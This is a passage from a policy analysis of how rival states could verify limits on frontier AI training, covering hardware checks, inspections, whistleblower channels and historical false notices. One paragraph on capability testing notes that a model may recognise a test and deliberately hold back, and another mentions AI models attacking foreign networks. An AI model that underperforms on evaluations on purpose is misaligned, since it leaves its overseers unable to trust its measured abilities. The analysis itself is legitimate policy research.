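The chips for these checks would sit in a data centre that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and secure the machines so that it could trust their results, while the laboratory's side would control what information left the building. Even an honest laboratory would normally produce small mismatches, because chips round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove these differences with fairly little overhead when a finished model answers questions. In training, the verifier would have to judge whether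 a mismatch was too large to be an accident.

A match would still not prove that the record was genuine. A cheat could join the records of two different runs, leaving only one false interval. Checking 60 of 1,000 intervals would find it only 6% of the time. A cheat could also write a program that pretends to train the model but copies in weights prepared earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest running tests that take little computing power on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. They also suggest using random starting values and a random order of training data that the laboratory can't choose. Researchers have tested such defences only a little, and a fixed random order doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

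A random number could also help expose a late notice. The verifier would issue it on the declared start date, and the laboratory would have to use it to set the order of the data. A run that secretly began a month earlier would have used a different order, so the laboratory would have to start again or fail the rerun. A sealed hash, by contrast, shows that a record already existed by a certain date.

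**Inspections.** Most of these devices do not exist yet in a form that two rival states could trust. The most precise power accounting might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean 100,000 sensors for Laboratory A alone. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology, because inspectors can already count chips, read serial numbers and install cameras. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for their own government, and an AI company has much more to fear from a visitor who understands its code than a power company has from one who understands its reactor.

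### Asking the people who work there

Laboratory A's engineers would know the real start date without any sensors. Baker and colleagues counted the named contributors who worked on several large AI projects, finding 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew about an undeclared run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 26%.

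Employees therefore need a safe way to talk to the verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. An employee could read the part of the declaration about their own work and say whether it was right. The verifier could also use these visits to interview several engineers separately about the run and look for contradictions.

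In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) also suggests financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. An American programme for reporting financial crime offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher considers written statements from five or more employees in different parts of a company, but expects them to achieve little against a highly competent cheat.

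These methods need less new technology than sensors do, but rival governments would find it very hard to give each other private access to their engineers. Private meetings with Chinese AI engineers would give American officials an excellent chance to recruit spies, and Washington would have the same worry about its own engineers. A state can also limit a secret project to a few loyal people, which becomes easier as AI takes over research work. If only 20 people know about the project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report falls to 18%.

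### Why understated ability is hardest to catch

A false chip count can conflict with power readings, shipping records and what visitors see, but there may be no evidence outside the laboratory to contradict a false test score. Outsiders can't test a model the company never releases, and its weights fit on a few storage drives, which are easy to hide. Scher lists model testing among 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, but notes that it can't work when development is entirely secret.

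The laboratory's use of chips wouldn't reveal a better method either. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. The final training run would still need a large data centre, but the data centre's size and power use would look the same with or without the new method.

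A false notice is hardest to detect when it reports an ordinary score. In the earlier example, Laboratory A reached 70% with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while its rival needed 9 × 10²⁶. Suppose the rival's own models score 55% at 3 × 10²⁶. If Laboratory A's notice also gives 55%, it will be consistent with everything the rival knows, and the rival will have no reason to look for the better method. A government that wanted to hide a lead in methods could therefore report the chips and dates accurately and falsify only the score.

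Testing a model directly can show that it has a capability, such as breaking into a test network, but not that it lacks one. A model that fails may be unable to do the task, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Scher therefore treats scores as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. The verifier also has to know that it is testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the code and weights used in the test with those used in training or deployment, inside a protected area of the chip.

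A model's release can reveal that an earlier notice understated its capabilities. If Laboratory A reported a test score of 55% in June and sells a model in September that scores 70%, its rival will want to know why. But the laboratory might truthfully answer that it had improved the model over the summer. It could also hide an understatement by selling a weaker version and keeping the best one. The comparison is much stronger evidence if an earlier declaration identified the exact weights, because the rival can then tell whether it is testing the same model.

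Anyone cheating on a training run at a known site would have to make the chips, the power readings and the records all agree, so the R Street Institute's objection that cheating would be invisible is overstated there. The objection is nearly right about the ability of an unreleased model, where the best evidence would probably come from someone who had seen the model's real score.

### How earlier omissions came to light

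Governments have given late, partial and false notices in many other fields. Outsiders discovered several of them without inspectors, because evidence crossed a border or somebody talked.

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor, but readings from elsewhere and the wind direction then pointed to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident, but that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a short announcement. Five months later, governments adopted a convention, which the Soviet Union joined, requiring states to give notice at once of a nuclear accident whose effects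 could cross their borders.

Unlike a training run, an AI system that attacks foreign networks would leave a similar trail. But while the mixture of elements in fallout identifies a reactor accident, investigators might struggle to tell whose model had attacked a network, or whether a model was responsible at all.

**Soviet biological weapons.** The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 convention. The only public sign of it was an outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The programme came to light in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments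 raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, 13 years after it happened.

This is the closest parallel to a hidden AI model. The work took place in laboratories that had an innocent explanation. Foreign governments had suspicions for a decade, and they learned more from one well-placed person than from all their other evidence. Inspectors who knew what to look for still couldn't force an admission.

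The first known cases of SARS, a lung disease that killed 774 people worldwide, appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. The World Health Organization heard rumours of an epidemic there on 10 February 2003, and the next day China reported 305 cases and five deaths. On 3 April the health minister said that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to the media that a single military hospital had about 60. On 20 April the government raised its count for Beijing from 37 to more than 330, and the minister and Beijing's mayor lost their posts.

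The rules at the time required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2005 the WHO's members adopted new rules, which took effect in 2007. A state must now report any event that may be an international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports, such as a doctor's letter or a newspaper story. It asks the government concerned whether the report is true, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO can keep its source secret where there is good reason. Governments still don't always meet these deadlines. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and it received information on 3 January. But the WHO was able to ask before China had formally notified it of anything.

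Under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures, states must invite foreign observers to exercises with 13,000 troops or more. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for Zapad 2017, their joint exercise that September. Western estimates ranged from about 40,000 to 100,000, partly because Russia held other exercises at the same time and counted them separately. NATO complained, but the document is not legally binding and carries no penalties, and Russia never accepted the higher figures.

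If states had to report training runs above 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a laboratory could divide a larger run into two stages, each just below the limit, and call the second a separate run. Its government might then be able to defend every number it had reported. To prevent this, an agreement would need to count all the training that went into a model toward the limit.

**Chinese subsidies.** Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must regularly report their subsidies to industry. By October 2011, China had done so only once in almost ten years of membership. That month, the United States submitted its own list of nearly 200 Chinese subsidy programmes, compiled largely from China's published laws and official documents. China submitted its second report the same month, but it covered only the years up to 2008. China didn't report subsidies from its local governments until 2016, after more American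 submissions.

### Raising a suspicion without exposing the source

A state that discovers a false notice may be reluctant to mention it, because doing so could expose its source. If Beijing asked why Laboratory A had started a month before the date in the notice, Washington would wonder who had told Beijing and would start looking for a spy. A more exact question would narrow the search, because fewer people would have known the details.

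One solution is a right to request inspections without giving a reason. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year without accusing the other of anything. Suppose there are 50 declared data centres and the rival may inspect any 20 of them each year. The average site would be inspected in 40% of years, so an inspection of Laboratory A would reveal very little about the rival's sources. The inspectors could then cite the meter readings as evidence of the early start, without disclosing how the rival first learned of it.

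The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues handles this less well. It allows up to 20 special inspections a year on each member's territory, with access within 24 hours. In that time a state could delete files but not remove 100,000 chips. However, someone must first present credible information to an executive council, which must approve the inspection unanimously. The United States and China would be its first two members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The council's technical body must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both governments, so a secret American tip about a Chinese data centre would reach Beijing. The draft protects the identity of whistleblowers, but a detailed tip can identify a person even without a name.

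Another approach, based on the WHO's rules, is for an international body to ask about a suspected violation without revealing its source. Washington and Beijing would have to trust that body with their secrets, and they may be unwilling to. Otherwise, a state can look for public evidence of the same violation, such as a permit or a job advertisement, and cite that instead.

Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If Beijing couldn't account for 18 days of Laboratory A's computing, the commission might learn that a cooling failure had slowed the chips. If Beijing wasn't satisfied with the answer, it could rerun more samples and interview more staff, then ask for more intrusive access, and in an extreme case demand that the chips be switched off during the investigation. Partial penalties could discourage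 a state from committing many small violations that each look like an accident.

A state with a clear right to an answer may still not get one. The Vienna Document gives a state 48 hours to explain unusual military activity. Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022 to ask about the Russian forces on its border. Russia didn't reply in time, and invaded on 24 February.

### Why counter-notification might suit AI

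The American list of Chinese subsidies was a counter-notification, one state's formal report of an activity that another should have notified but didn't. The WTO's rules require a member to raise the matter with the other government first. If that government doesn't promptly report the subsidy, the member may itself report it to the responsible committee. The report doesn't start a legal case or impose a penalty, so the other government can submit the missing notification without admitting wrongdoing.

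Under a similar rule for AI, if Chinese analysts found a large American data centre that was missing from the agreed list, Beijing might first ask Washington about it privately. Washington would have 30 days to add the site or explain why it didn't qualify. If it did neither, Beijing would file its own entry, with a location, an estimated capacity and the public evidence for both. Washington could correct the entry at any time, but only by supplying better information.

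This would reduce what a state gains from silence, because its rival would publish an estimate anyway, perhaps one that was too high. It would also help to distinguish careless governments from dishonest ones. A ministry that had overlooked a site would probably add it quickly, while one that was hiding something would have to invent an explanation.

Counter-notification works best where outsiders have evidence they can cite, such as a building, a permit or an attack on their own networks. If Chinese investigators had traced one of the July 2026 intrusions to an American model before the companies announced them, China could have filed a report without waiting for the United States. A secret test score leaves no such evidence. A state that learned the real score from a spy could hardly publish it, and one that only suspected the score was higher than reported would have nothing to submit.

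The method would also favour the more secretive country, because American data centres leave more public records than Chinese ones. Each report would show the other side which traces to hide next time. China might well respond by publishing less, and the United States would then have to rely more on evidence it couldn't disclose.
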